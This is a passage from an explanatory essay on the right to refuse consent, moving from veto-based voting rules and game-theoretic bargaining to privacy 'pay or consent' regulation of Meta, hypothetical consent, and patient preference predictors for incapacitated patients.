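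Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets. In CoVal, people ranked four AI-generated responses to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. Another dataset came from surveys of voters at real elections. A third used 301 people's views about which kidney patients should have priority, applied to simulated patients. In the Moral Machine dataset, the voters were 137 countries, whose preferences came from people's judgements about dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers generated the fifth artificially.

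| Dataset | Votes | Veto core passed an option that most voters refused | Majority threshold passed an option that a minority could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The approval-weighted rule never failed in either way, but this is not evidence for it, because its definition rules out both failures. The experiments show that the other rules' failures are common. In the political data, about 4 per cent of voters typically accepted the least popular option that the veto core passed. However, in 132 of the 175 CoVal votes with at least one response that everyone accepted, the approval-weighted rule also passed a response that somebody refused. Dong and colleagues remove this fault by adding a test that compares the options in pairs.

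They assume that voters answer honestly and leave strategic voting for later work. This assumption favours the veto core, where accepting an option only removes a voter's power to block it, so a strategic voter would refuse everything except her favourite.

Their other main assumption is the threshold, which implies that nobody refuses an option she rates above one she accepts. This holds automatically in the kidney and Moral Machine data, because the researchers used each voter's estimated utilities to calculate what she would accept. It often failed in the political surveys, where voters marked for themselves which candidates they approved. Dong and colleagues report that many of these voters ranked a candidate they had rejected above one they had approved.

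B is such a voter. She likes the route through the middle of her field best but refuses it, and she accepts the one along the hedge. If she rates the middle route at 1 and the hedge route at 0.3, her threshold would have to be above 1 to refuse the first and no higher than 0.3 to accept the second, which is impossible. Dong and colleagues repair ballots like this by raising the rating of an accepted option until it reaches the voter's threshold. In B's case, the repair sets the threshold at 1, raises the hedge route to 1, and adds a special mark to the middle route to show that she refused it. The rules can then process her ballot, but it now records that she likes the two routes equally, when she prefers the middle one.

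## How does game theory treat a refusal to cooperate?

A game form lists the moves open to B, including refusal. Game theorists add a payoff for each outcome and work out what rational players would do, so in their models a refusal is worth whatever B gets after making it. That payoff sets the participation constraint in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who will pursue their own interests. In bargaining theory, it forms part of the disagreement point.

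### The participation constraint

A participation constraint requires that each person do at least as well by taking part in a scheme as by staying out. Suppose A pays B a price t for the path, so that he gains 10 − t and she gains t − 4. If each gets 0 without a deal, the constraints are

10 − t ≥ 0 and t − 4 ≥ 0,

and the price must lie between 4 and 10. An optimiser that maximised the total subject to these constraints could not build the path for nothing, although the total would be 6 at any price. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, uses the negotiators' name for this range, the zone of possible agreement. Each side's fallback, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", determines where the zone lies and whether it exists at all.

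The constraint gives B a veto here only because she gets 0 by refusing. If A could lawfully build without B's consent, B would get −4 by refusing, and a price of 0 would satisfy her constraint. The modeller therefore puts B's right to refuse into the model when choosing B's fallback payoff.

Economists often use the constraint to predict behaviour, without suggesting that anyone has a duty to satisfy it. A shop that ignores it has no customers, but a government that can compel people to pay taxes can ignore it. The constraint also depends on payoffs and not on whether B agrees, so A satisfied it when he left £800 on B's doorstep.

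### The price of the path

Many prices satisfy both constraints. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among them. Let d_A and d_B be what A and B get if they fail to agree. These two numbers are the disagreement point, and Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B).

Nash proved that maximising the product of two players' gains is the only bargaining solution that meets four conditions. No other available outcome would make both players better off, and the solution treats players in identical positions alike. The outcome also stays the same if a player's utilities are rescaled, or if options the players would not have chosen are removed. The rescaling condition means that A's gains and B's don't need a common scale. If they are bargaining over a price, doubling all of B's utilities doubles the product at every price, so the same price still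 maximises it.

In the path example, both get 0 if they disagree, so the product is (10 − t)(t − 4), where t is the price. The product is largest at t = 7, where each gains 3 and the product is 9. At a price of 6 or 8, the product is 8.

Suppose A can flood B's field at no cost to himself and threatens to do so if she refuses. If the flood would cost her h, the product becomes (10 − t)(t − 4 + h), and the price that maximises it is 7 − h/2.

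| Loss A threatens | Price | A's gain | B's gain if she agrees | B's gain if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −1.5 | −9 |

Nash's solution here splits the gain from agreement equally between the two players, and that gain includes escaping the flood. When A threatens a loss of 9, agreement is worth 6 + 9 = 15 to the pair, so each gains 7.5. This leaves B at −1.5, which is worse than if A had left her alone but better than if she refused. If the threatened loss were 20, the price would be −3, meaning B would be paying A to take his path. B's participation constraint holds in every row, so the constraint alone doesn't show whether she is consenting or submitting.

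The modeller might add a rule that B must end up no worse off than if A had left her alone. With a threatened loss of 9, this would raise the price from 2.5 to only 4, and A would keep the whole gain of 6. The rule would still allow a price of 4.5, which leaves B 0.5 ahead. To get back to a price of 7, the modeller has to keep the flood out of the disagreement point.

### Threats and offers

In 1953 Nash let the players choose the disagreement point. Each first commits to a threat, and if they then fail to agree, both must carry out their threats. When the players can pay each other, as here, A's final payoff is (6 + d_A − d_B)/2, so A wants the threat that maximises d_A − d_B and B wants the one that minimises it. A threat can help A even if carrying it out would hurt him too. Threatening a flood that would do 5 of damage to B and 2 to A would bring the price down to 5.5. But if B could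 also threaten to do 5 of damage to A, and neither threat would hurt the player carrying it out, the price would go back to 7.

This theory gives a definite fallback, but it makes B's terms depend on how much damage she can do. It also works only if something binds A to his threat. Once B has refused, causing the flood would only leave A worse off, so she may refuse because she expects him not to do it.

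In his essay "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes refusing worse for the recipient than that baseline would have been. Nozick saw that "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some service. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one may be whichever the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

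His suggestion is less convincing in milder cases. Suppose A has cleared B's ditch every winter as a favour, and now says he will stop unless she allows the path. By that suggestion, A is threatening B because she prefers the usual course, although he never owed her the work. Alan Wertheimer, in *Coercion* (1987), used a moral baseline instead. On his account, A coerces B if his proposal is wrong to make and leaves her no reasonable alternative to accepting it. A may stop doing B a favour, but he may not flood her field, so only the proposal to flood it is a threat.

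This fits the field well, but a moral baseline has awkward results elsewhere. It implies that a robber who drops his gun because the police will otherwise shoot him is not coerced if the police are doing nothing wrong, yet he seems to be. Wertheimer's account also requires the modeller to make a moral judgement, because she needs to know what A owes B before she can set the disagreement point and calculate a price.

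### Boundaries

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has suggested deriving the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if negotiation fails, from how the players are separated. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) argues that utility theory and game theory lack the concept of a boundary, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard or a national border. A constant disagreement point makes sense only if something protects what each side gets after walking away from the effects of the negotiation itself. For many people, their home provides that protection, and norms such as minding one's own business and not threatening people help to keep it safe.

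To find the disagreement point, Critch would first look for a physical boundary strong enough for each side to retreat behind. If there isn't one, a social convention may protect a weaker boundary. Failing that, he would consider whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing their own positions. In the path example, B's hedge marks a boundary that the flood would cross, so her fallback stays at 0 and the price at 7. Critch also uses boundaries to explain asking permission. For example, an employee has to ask before hugging his boss because the hug would cross the boundary of her personal space.

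In response to Critch's proposal, Jan Kulveit objected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others had already written a great deal about the boundaries of living systems. Critch agreed, but said that economists and game theorists had not taken enough notice of that work. Vladimir Nesov suggested that the fallback may itself be a bargain. In his account, if two parties can't reach a deal without crossing a boundary, they move towards conflict and bargain again behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. If that fails, they escalate further. This is a problem for Critch's proposal, because if B's refusal only leads to bargaining over whether A will flood her field, her fallback again includes the flood.

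Two other readers discussed Adam and Ehud Kalai's "coco" solution, which doesn't assume a constant disagreement point. John Wentworth pointed out that it needs no comparison of utility between people, only money (or something like it) in amounts small enough for utility to rise roughly in proportion. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the amounts are too large for that in the games that matter most. Even when Wentworth's condition holds, the coco solution doesn't protect B, because it also depends on A's power to harm her and gives the same prices as the table above.

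Boundaries don't protect against pressure that doesn't cross them. Sebenius advises negotiators to evaluate the other side's fallback and consider whether to make it worse. In one of his examples, a party whose finances improve with time keeps saying no while the delay bankrupts the other. A could put similar pressure on B without touching her hedge. Sebenius also observes that many parties will still deal with each other after a no, such as a married couple, or a sole supplier and the only maker of a product that uses its component. They can't treat going home as a fallback independent of the other side. The parties may also be fighting over where the boundary lies, as Critch recognises in the case of war.

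### Punishing a refusal

A's threat of a flood would not be credible if carrying it out lowered his own payoff and he dealt with B only once. If they deal with each other every year, he may carry it out to keep her from refusing again. Suppose that each year the path raises A's payoff by 10 and lowers B's by 4, and that after a refusal he can give up 1 to cause a flood that lowers her payoff by 9. They could settle into the following pattern.

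- B lets A cross for nothing.
- If she refuses, he floods her field, and the next year she lets him cross again.
- If he ever fails to flood the field after a refusal, she never lets him cross again.

B would lose 9 that year if she refused, instead of 4, so she doesn't refuse. If she did, A could accept a loss of 1 for the flood and keep a benefit of 10 in every later year. He would do so as long as a payoff next year mattered at least one-eleventh as much to him as the same payoff now. Neither can gain by departing from the pattern, even after a refusal, so it is an equilibrium and the threat is credible.

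The same two people could instead settle into an equilibrium in which B refuses every year and A never floods her field, because a flood wouldn't change her answer. In another equilibrium, A pays her 7 a year, and if he ever crosses without paying, she locks the gate for good. He can gain 10 once by cheating or 3 every year by paying, so he pays if next year's payoff matters at least 70 per cent as much to him as this year's. The prospect of losing access for good then protects B's right to refuse.

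Folk theorems generalise the point. If the players are patient enough, equilibria can support almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the worst level the others can force on her. Game theorists call such payoffs individually rational, a term they also use for the participation constraint. But A can hold B down to −4 in this example, so a payoff of −3 would count as individually rational for her, although she would get 0 if he left her alone. Critch notes that so many equilibria leave little basis for predictions or recommendations.

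In a prisoner's dilemma, theorists usually call the two moves "cooperate" and "defect". Lewd defects if he buys a copy of the book after promising not to read it. If a modeller counts letting A cross as cooperation, B defects by refusing, although she promised nothing. In both cases the model treats defection as a move that future losses can deter. The payoffs alone don't show that Lewd broke an agreement while B exercised a right.

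### What a right to refuse costs

Protecting B's fallback has a cost even when nobody makes threats. Suppose A and B each now know only their own figure, and that the path's value to A, v, and its cost to B, c, are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. If they built the path whenever v was greater than c, the average gain would be about £167 (one-sixth of £1,000).

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no scheme can achieve this if it also meets three requirements. Each person acts in their own interest, given what they know. Each expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out, whatever their own figure is. And nobody outside the deal subsidises it. The most that a scheme meeting all three can do is to build the path whenever v exceeds c by at least £250. Measured in thousands of pounds, the difference g = v − c has density 1 − g when it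 is positive, so the average gain is

∫ g(1 − g) dg, taken from ¼ to 1, which equals 9/64.

That is about £141. Taking the integral from 0 instead gives the full 1/6.

A simple procedure achieves the 9/64. A and B each write down a price in secret, and if his is at least as high as hers, they trade halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which A bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and B asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, again in thousands of pounds. If the path is worth £600 to him and costs her £400, he bids £483 and she asks for £517. A deal would have gained them £200 between them, but they fail to trade because he bids less than the path is worth to him and she asks for more than it costs her, each to get a better price.

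If B can't stay out, a planner can avoid this loss. Suppose both must report their figures, A gets the path whenever v is greater than c, and he pays B

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether he gets it or not. Each does best on average by reporting honestly, so the path goes ahead exactly when it should. But the payment can be negative. An owner to whom the path would cost the full £1,000 keeps her field and still pays A £83 on average. She would rather have nothing to do with the scheme. A planner who cared only about the total would make her join, since letting people stay out lowers the average gain by about £26, or 16 per cent. A liability rule avoids the theorem in a similar way, by taking away B's right to stay out.

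The size of the loss depends on how the figures are distributed and on who owns what at the start. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who own something in roughly equal shares can divide it efficiently without forcing anyone to take part. Each partner may end up buying or selling, and so has less reason to exaggerate in one direction. B owns the whole field, so her right to refuse causes a larger loss than it would if ownership were shared roughly equally.

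### The dissent offer

A firm can profit by lowering the other side's fallback without threatening to damage anything. In *Consumer Consent Regulation*, Strausz (2025) studies a monopolist whose good costs nothing to produce. Consumers value the good at different amounts between 0 and 1. If the firm collects a consumer's data, it learns the most she would pay and charges her that amount. The law requires her consent, but the firm also chooses its "dissent offer", the terms for anyone who refuses.

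If valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average results per consumer are as follows.

| | Price after consent | Price after refusal | Firm's profit | Consumer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data collection | – | 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Firm sets the dissent offer | Her full valuation | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Law caps the dissent price at 0.5 | Her full valuation | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

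A consumer who values the good at 0.8 would have bought it for 0.5 before data collection and gained 0.3. When the price of refusing is 10, she does no better by refusing, so she consents, pays 0.8 and gains nothing. The firm makes the same profit as it would if the law didn't require consent. It could also make this profit by refusing to serve people who withhold their data. If refusing is unpleasant enough, the firm doesn't have to compensate people for their data, which Strausz suggests may help to explain the "privacy paradox", in which people say they value their privacy highly but give up their data for very little.

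Capping the dissent price at 0.5 means consumers can still refuse and buy the good at the old price. Those who value it at more than 0.5 do so. Those who value it less consent and pay their full valuation, whereas before they would not have bought it. The firm gains and no consumer is worse off. A regulator who doesn't know the right figure should guess low, because with these valuations any cap from about 0.29 to 0.5 leaves both sides at least as well off as before, while a cap above 0.5 would hurt some consumers.

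California's privacy law is less demanding. It lets a business charge different prices if the difference is "reasonably related" to the value of the consumer's data. Strausz interprets a reasonable offer as one that is best for the firm given what it infers from the refusal. A dissent price of 1 passes this test. If everybody who values the good at less than 1 consents, the firm can infer that anyone who refuses values it at 1. Strausz also claims that no lower price would pass, which seems to be a mistake. If only people with valuations above 0.5 refuse, charging them 0.5 earns 0.5 per person, while charging 0.6 would lose a fifth of them and earn an average of 0.48 per person. But his main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, because a rule that allows both 0.5 and 1 doesn't stop the firm from choosing 1.

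The model gives the firm a lot of power. Strausz accepts that competition, or worry about losing customers' goodwill, could limit how bad a dissent offer can be, and that real data are imperfect.

### Pay or consent

In November 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its European users an explicit way to refuse personalised advertising. They could consent to it or pay for a version without adverts, which cost up to €12.99 a month according to The Current. A few months earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that Meta could not rely on its standard terms of service to justify using people's data for such advertising. In *Consent as Friction*, Guggenberger interprets the ruling as requiring an equivalent alternative that uses less data, with at most a minimal fee. He thinks even five dollars a month would probably be too much.

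The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates the largest platforms. Under Article 5(2), users who refuse to let a platform combine their data across its services must get a less personalised but equivalent alternative, as SCL's *European Commission says Meta’s “pay or consent” model breaches Digital Markets Act* explains. This rule regulates the quality of the dissent offer, while Strausz's cap limits its price. The quality rule is probably easier to enforce, since officials can compare two existing services without working out what the firm would have charged in a world without data collection.

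On 23 April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million. *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (Munch, 2025) reports the Commission's finding that Meta's scheme offered no equivalent service using less data and did not let users consent freely. The decision covers March to November 2024, when paying was the only alternative to consent. In Wertheimer's terms, the Digital Markets Act creates a new moral and legal baseline. A firm normally has no duty to serve people on terms they like better, but a platform covered by Article 5(2) owes them an equivalent service.

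Meta also has interests in the bargain. In *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, Barczentewicz criticises the Commission for neglecting the small businesses that depend on personalised adverts. He adds that the Commission declined to consider the effect on Meta's profits unless the company applied for relief on the ground that its EU operations were at risk. A rule that protects users' fallback can make Meta's worse, and if serving people who refuse became unprofitable enough, the company might prefer to leave Europe.

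Meta introduced a free version with less personalised adverts in November 2024 and has changed its scheme several times since. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that from January 2026 users could choose between sharing all their data and sharing less, with more limited personalisation. Meta (2026) said in its March compliance report that it complied fully with the Act. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, disagreed that month and concluded that most of the problems remained.

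Meta challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in July 2025. It argues that the Commission wrongly assessed the version without adverts and misinterpreted an earlier judgment, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025). Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report* says the appeal was still pending when the Commission published its annual report on the Act in May 2026. In June, Euronews (2026) reported a ruling that the Commission had failed to make its case properly, but that ruling concerned Facebook Marketplace, not the fine.

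## Can predicted or hypothetical consent replace asking?

Users can refuse Meta's terms only because Meta asks them. Some philosophers and economists argue that asking isn't always necessary, because people would have agreed to be governed by a certain objective if asked under fair conditions. This is called hypothetical consent, meaning consent that a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. A might argue that before B knew whose field the path would cross, she would have accepted a rule to build every path whose gains exceed its losses. If hypothetical consent is enough, he may build the path even though she now refuses.

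### Choosing without knowing who you are

The economist John Harsanyi proposed the best-known argument of this kind in 1953. He imagined an impartial observer who compares social arrangements without knowing whose life she will lead.

1. She has the same chance, 1/n, of being each of n people, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their position.
2. She is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so she prefers the arrangement with the higher expected utility.
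3. Being person i in arrangement x is worth uᵢ(x) to her, as it is to person i, and everyone's utilities are on a common scale.
4. Arrangement x is therefore worth (u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x))/n to her, so she prefers the arrangement with the highest average utility.

If the number of people is fixed, the option with the highest average also has the highest total, so she chooses as a utilitarian would. In the field example, she has an even chance of being A or B, so the path is worth (10 − 4)/2 = 3 to her.

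Amartya Sen objected that this is not yet an argument for maximising welfare, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are. Suppose one arrangement gives two people a utility of 36 each, and another gives one of them 100 and the other 0. The observer prefers the second because its average utility is higher, at 50. But if each person's welfare were the square root of their utility, average welfare would be 6 in the first and 5 in the second.

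John Rawls began from a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different result. His choosers agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their talents, wealth and values from them. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they have no grounds for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy. Because some positions could be intolerable, they need principles they could live with whoever they turn out to be. Rawls argued that they would first guarantee everyone equal basic liberties, then require fair equality of opportunity and allow economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off group. This resembles the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best.

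| | A | B | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path, no payment | 10 | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Path, A pays B 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Harsanyi's observer ranks the two paths equally, and both above having no path. Someone using maximin ranks the paid path first and the unpaid one last. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that maximin is absurd as a general rule, since a person following it would keep a dull job in New York and turn down a good one in Chicago because the plane might crash. Rawls defended it only for the special choice behind the veil, and he meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, not for decisions about footpaths. Their dispute is largely about how to describe the choosers, so A can't settle it by asking what people would choose.

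Neither ranking depends on B's answer, so both place the path with a payment above no path even if she refuses the money. She has a veto only if the choosers decide to give people one, as Rawls's choosers might when they list the basic liberties.

### Consent in advance

In 1980 the legal scholar Richard Posner used advance consent to defend wealth maximisation, the principle that courts should choose the rules that maximise the total value of goods and rights, measured by what people would pay for them or accept to give them up. He pointed out that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided there was no fraud, and thought people injured in road accidents could be in a similar position. Suppose the law could make drivers pay for every injury they cause, or only for those they cause carelessly. If the second rule is cheaper to run, a driver's insurance,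 including cover for her own injuries, might cost £260 a year instead of £300. Every driver would then choose that rule in advance. A driver who later suffers an injury that is nobody's fault can't sue, but the lower premiums have already compensated her for the risk.

Posner recognised that the argument is weaker when a rule burdens some people and benefits others. A pedestrian who never drives bears the risk without saving on premiums. B is in the same position if she never wants to cross anyone else's field.

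The philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already answered this kind of argument in 1973, when discussing Rawls. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is "no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more, a buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday. Replying to Posner in 1980, Dworkin added that consenting to a rule is different from standing to gain by it. The lottery player bought a ticket, whereas the injured driver may never have heard of the rule.

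Dworkin still found a use for hypothetical agreement. In his example, poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing from the deck. One of them refuses to start again because he is about to win, although he would have accepted that solution before the game. The others can point this out to show that starting again is fair and that he objects only because he would lose money, but they can't claim that he has agreed to it.

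Hypothetical consent can therefore help A judge whether the path is fair to B or good for her without releasing him from his duty to stay off her field. Harsanyi's and Rawls's arguments support using it only as evidence of this kind. If B would have accepted A's rule from behind a veil, he has some reason to think it fair, but she still hasn't given him permission. A fair rule might justify a council in building the path without her permission, as fair tax laws justify collecting taxes. The justification would then be the rule's fairness, and her hypothetical consent would only be a test of that fairness.

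### Waiving rights behind the veil

Some consequentialists have recently used the veil of ignorance to argue against any right that makes people worse off overall. Suppose six people know that one of them will be on a bridge and that a runaway trolley will kill the other five unless somebody pushes him off. Before they learn who will be where, each has a one-in-six chance of dying under a rule that permits pushing and a five-in-six chance under a rule that forbids it. A prudent person would therefore waive the right not to be pushed if the others did too. It then seems odd to insist on the right out of respect for these people, since they would rather give it up.

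Critics object that people cannot repeal a moral rule by agreement. Defenders reply that people could agree to live by different rules and teach those to their children. But this reply describes an actual agreement. If all six people had signed a waiver, pushing the man would be much easier to defend, although under ordinary consent he could withdraw when he saw the trolley coming. If nobody signed anything, Dworkin's objection applies.

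Upholding the right also doesn't force it on anyone, because its holder can waive it. People who liked the bargain could join a public register, as organ donors do. The argument succeeds only if the bargain also binds people who would not join.

It also assumes that prudent people care only about how well their lives are likely to go. Somebody might accept a greater risk of death in return for the inviolability that Frances Kamm describes. Few people would accept a five-in-six risk of death instead of a one-in-six risk to have it, but many would probably rather keep the right to refuse when only a footpath is at stake.

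### Actual and ideal consent

The choosers behind the veil have lost the information that makes them different people. Hypothetical consent seems more relevant when it concerns a particular person with her own character. Meacham gives the example of a man from an isolated tribe who is bleeding to death. A medic must put a needle in his arm to give him a blood transfusion. The man knows nothing of modern medicine and does not consent, but he would if he understood what the needle was for.

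On what Meacham calls the actual approach, a person consents only if he agrees while informed, competent and uncoerced. On the ideal approach, he counts as consenting if he would consent in a hypothetical situation where the agent does the act and he is informed, competent and uncoerced. His utility and the relevant parts of his personality stay the same in that situation. The man consents to the needle on the ideal approach but not on the actual one. Meacham expects most people to feel torn, and treats both approaches as viable.

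His own theory, which discounts losses that people validly consent to, appears to require the transfusion on both approaches. The man doesn't understand his situation, so he hasn't validly consented to going without blood, and his death counts in full. The approaches give different answers once the medic is also under a constraint against touching people without valid consent. That constraint forbids the transfusion on the actual approach but allows it on the ideal one.

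The wording of the imagined situation can also change the answer. Suppose someone kills himself while too ill to be competent, and would never do so if he were well. Under Meacham's ideal test, we imagine that he is competent and still kills himself, and ask whether he would consent. The answer is trivially yes. Peter Graham suggested dropping the assumption that the act takes place. We then ask only whether he would consent if he were competent, and the answer is no.

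David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why people feel torn about such cases. He distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation is living in a way that fits one's deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can't give a person the final say, because she hasn't actually consented. But if she would consent because of her deep commitments, acting on that hypothetical consent can help keep her life in line with them. Hypothetical consent therefore matters where non-alienation is at stake and sovereignty doesn't take priority.

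The medic can appeal to non-alienation, because the man wants to live and the transfusion serves that wish. Sovereignty is harder to assess. An uninformed yes would not have been valid consent, but even an uninformed refusal leaves the medic's duty in place. If there is time, the medic should explain and ask again. If there isn't, the medic has a strong case for using the needle, though that case rests partly on the emergency.

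Enoch's distinction counts against using the veil of ignorance as a substitute for asking. The veil hides each person's commitments, so a choice made behind it is little evidence of what would fit B's life. For example, her promise to her brother would not affect that choice.

### What relatives know

Between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when a key medical decision is due, according to Funer and Hempeler (2026) in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. If such a patient left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the same decision should be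 made for them.

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. The studies asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, and asked surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that accuracy was 79 per cent for scenarios about the patient's current health but 58 per cent for dementia.

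Surrogates can have a high accuracy rate even when they know little about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports answers from 200 patient-surrogate pairs about imagined strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Since 97.5 per cent of patients and 97.5 per cent of surrogates said yes, they would agree by chance in 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1 per cent of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

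Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule that used no personal information. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. Where a scenario gave no probabilities, they applied the rule according to whether the prognosis sounded good or bad. In the scenarios they could compare, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were easier than most in the review, and all the answers were about imagined illnesses.

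### Predicting a patient's answer

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. Large surveys would record people's characteristics and the treatments they would want, and a statistical model would use the results to estimate what a new patient would choose. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the predictor. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, provide a default that relatives may reject, or provide a default that holds unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The third role comes closest to treating a prediction as authority.

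Critics objected that the choices of similar people are a poor basis for respecting an individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version built on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words come next. Developers would train the model further on a patient's own emails, posts and medical records, and doctors could then ask it what the patient would want.

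Nobody has yet tested that version in full. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of model on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Their models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, and were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time. The models did better than the participants' partners, but they covered only one decision.

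Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are also encouraged by a study that used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people with a language model. They suggest that accuracy of about 85 per cent would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the study's 85 per cent is the simulation's rate of agreement with people's answers divided by the rate at which those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, a score of 85 per cent would mean that the simulation matched only 68 per cent of them, so the score isn't comparable with the surrogates' 68 per cent.

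In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if a patient once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her relatives don't need a personalised predictor to imitate her. They should read the message itself, with its date and context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the predictor relies on patterns from other people while still sounding like her. Marchegiani instead proposes a program that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word. The argument is a little too simple, since many scattered remarks could together indicate a preference that no single remark expresses. Still, showing the original statements makes it easier for relatives to see how much evidence there is.

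Funer and Hempeler would put more effort into helping people write advance directives, which are instructions for treatment if they lose capacity. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead changes decisions at the end of life. Nor has anyone yet shown that predictors can change these decisions. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that 18 years after the original proposal, no hospital or clinic had adopted one.

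### Would a perfect predictor make asking unnecessary?

If a predictor were never wrong about what a patient would say, the argument for relying on it would be that asking tells the doctor nothing new and the patient gets the treatment she would have chosen anyway. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, links this view to an idea of autonomy as authenticity, on which a decision respects a patient if it fits her preferences. For doctors who think of autonomy as sovereignty, the predictor achieves nothing, because the patient still doesn't decide. The survey's discussion points out that she doesn't decide when a relative chooses for her either.

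The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock supported the second view. Funer and Hempeler quote their remark that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one makes a decision as well as giving evidence of what she would decide. The comparison with promising supports this. Even if A knows for certain that a friend would promise to lend him £100 if he asked, she has no obligation to lend it until she promises. Likewise, A still has a duty to stay off B's field even if he knows she would say yes if he asked.

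If B hasn't decided whether to let A cross, a prediction that she would agree if asked is not consent on either the mental-state or the behavioural view. The mental-state view doesn't require B to say anything, so if a device could show that she had already decided to let A cross, Hurd could count that decision as consent.

People act on such predictions in daily life. Borrowing a friend's pen without asking usually doesn't wrong the friend. One explanation is that predicted consent is enough when little is at stake. Another is that friends have tacitly given each other standing permission to borrow pens, which is actual consent. The second explanation fits better with how people react to strangers, who are expected to ask even if they correctly predict that the owner wouldn't mind.

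Nobody can ask an unconscious patient for consent, and a perfect predictor of her choices would be better than a relative who is wrong a third of the time. But Earp and colleagues don't always want the predictor to give the answer she would have given. If she would have refused an injection she needed because of a strong fear of needles, they would want the predictor to follow her deeper values and recommend the injection. That may be the right advice once she is unconscious. If she were awake and competent, her refusal would still count, so a predictor built to follow her deeper values couldn't replace asking her.

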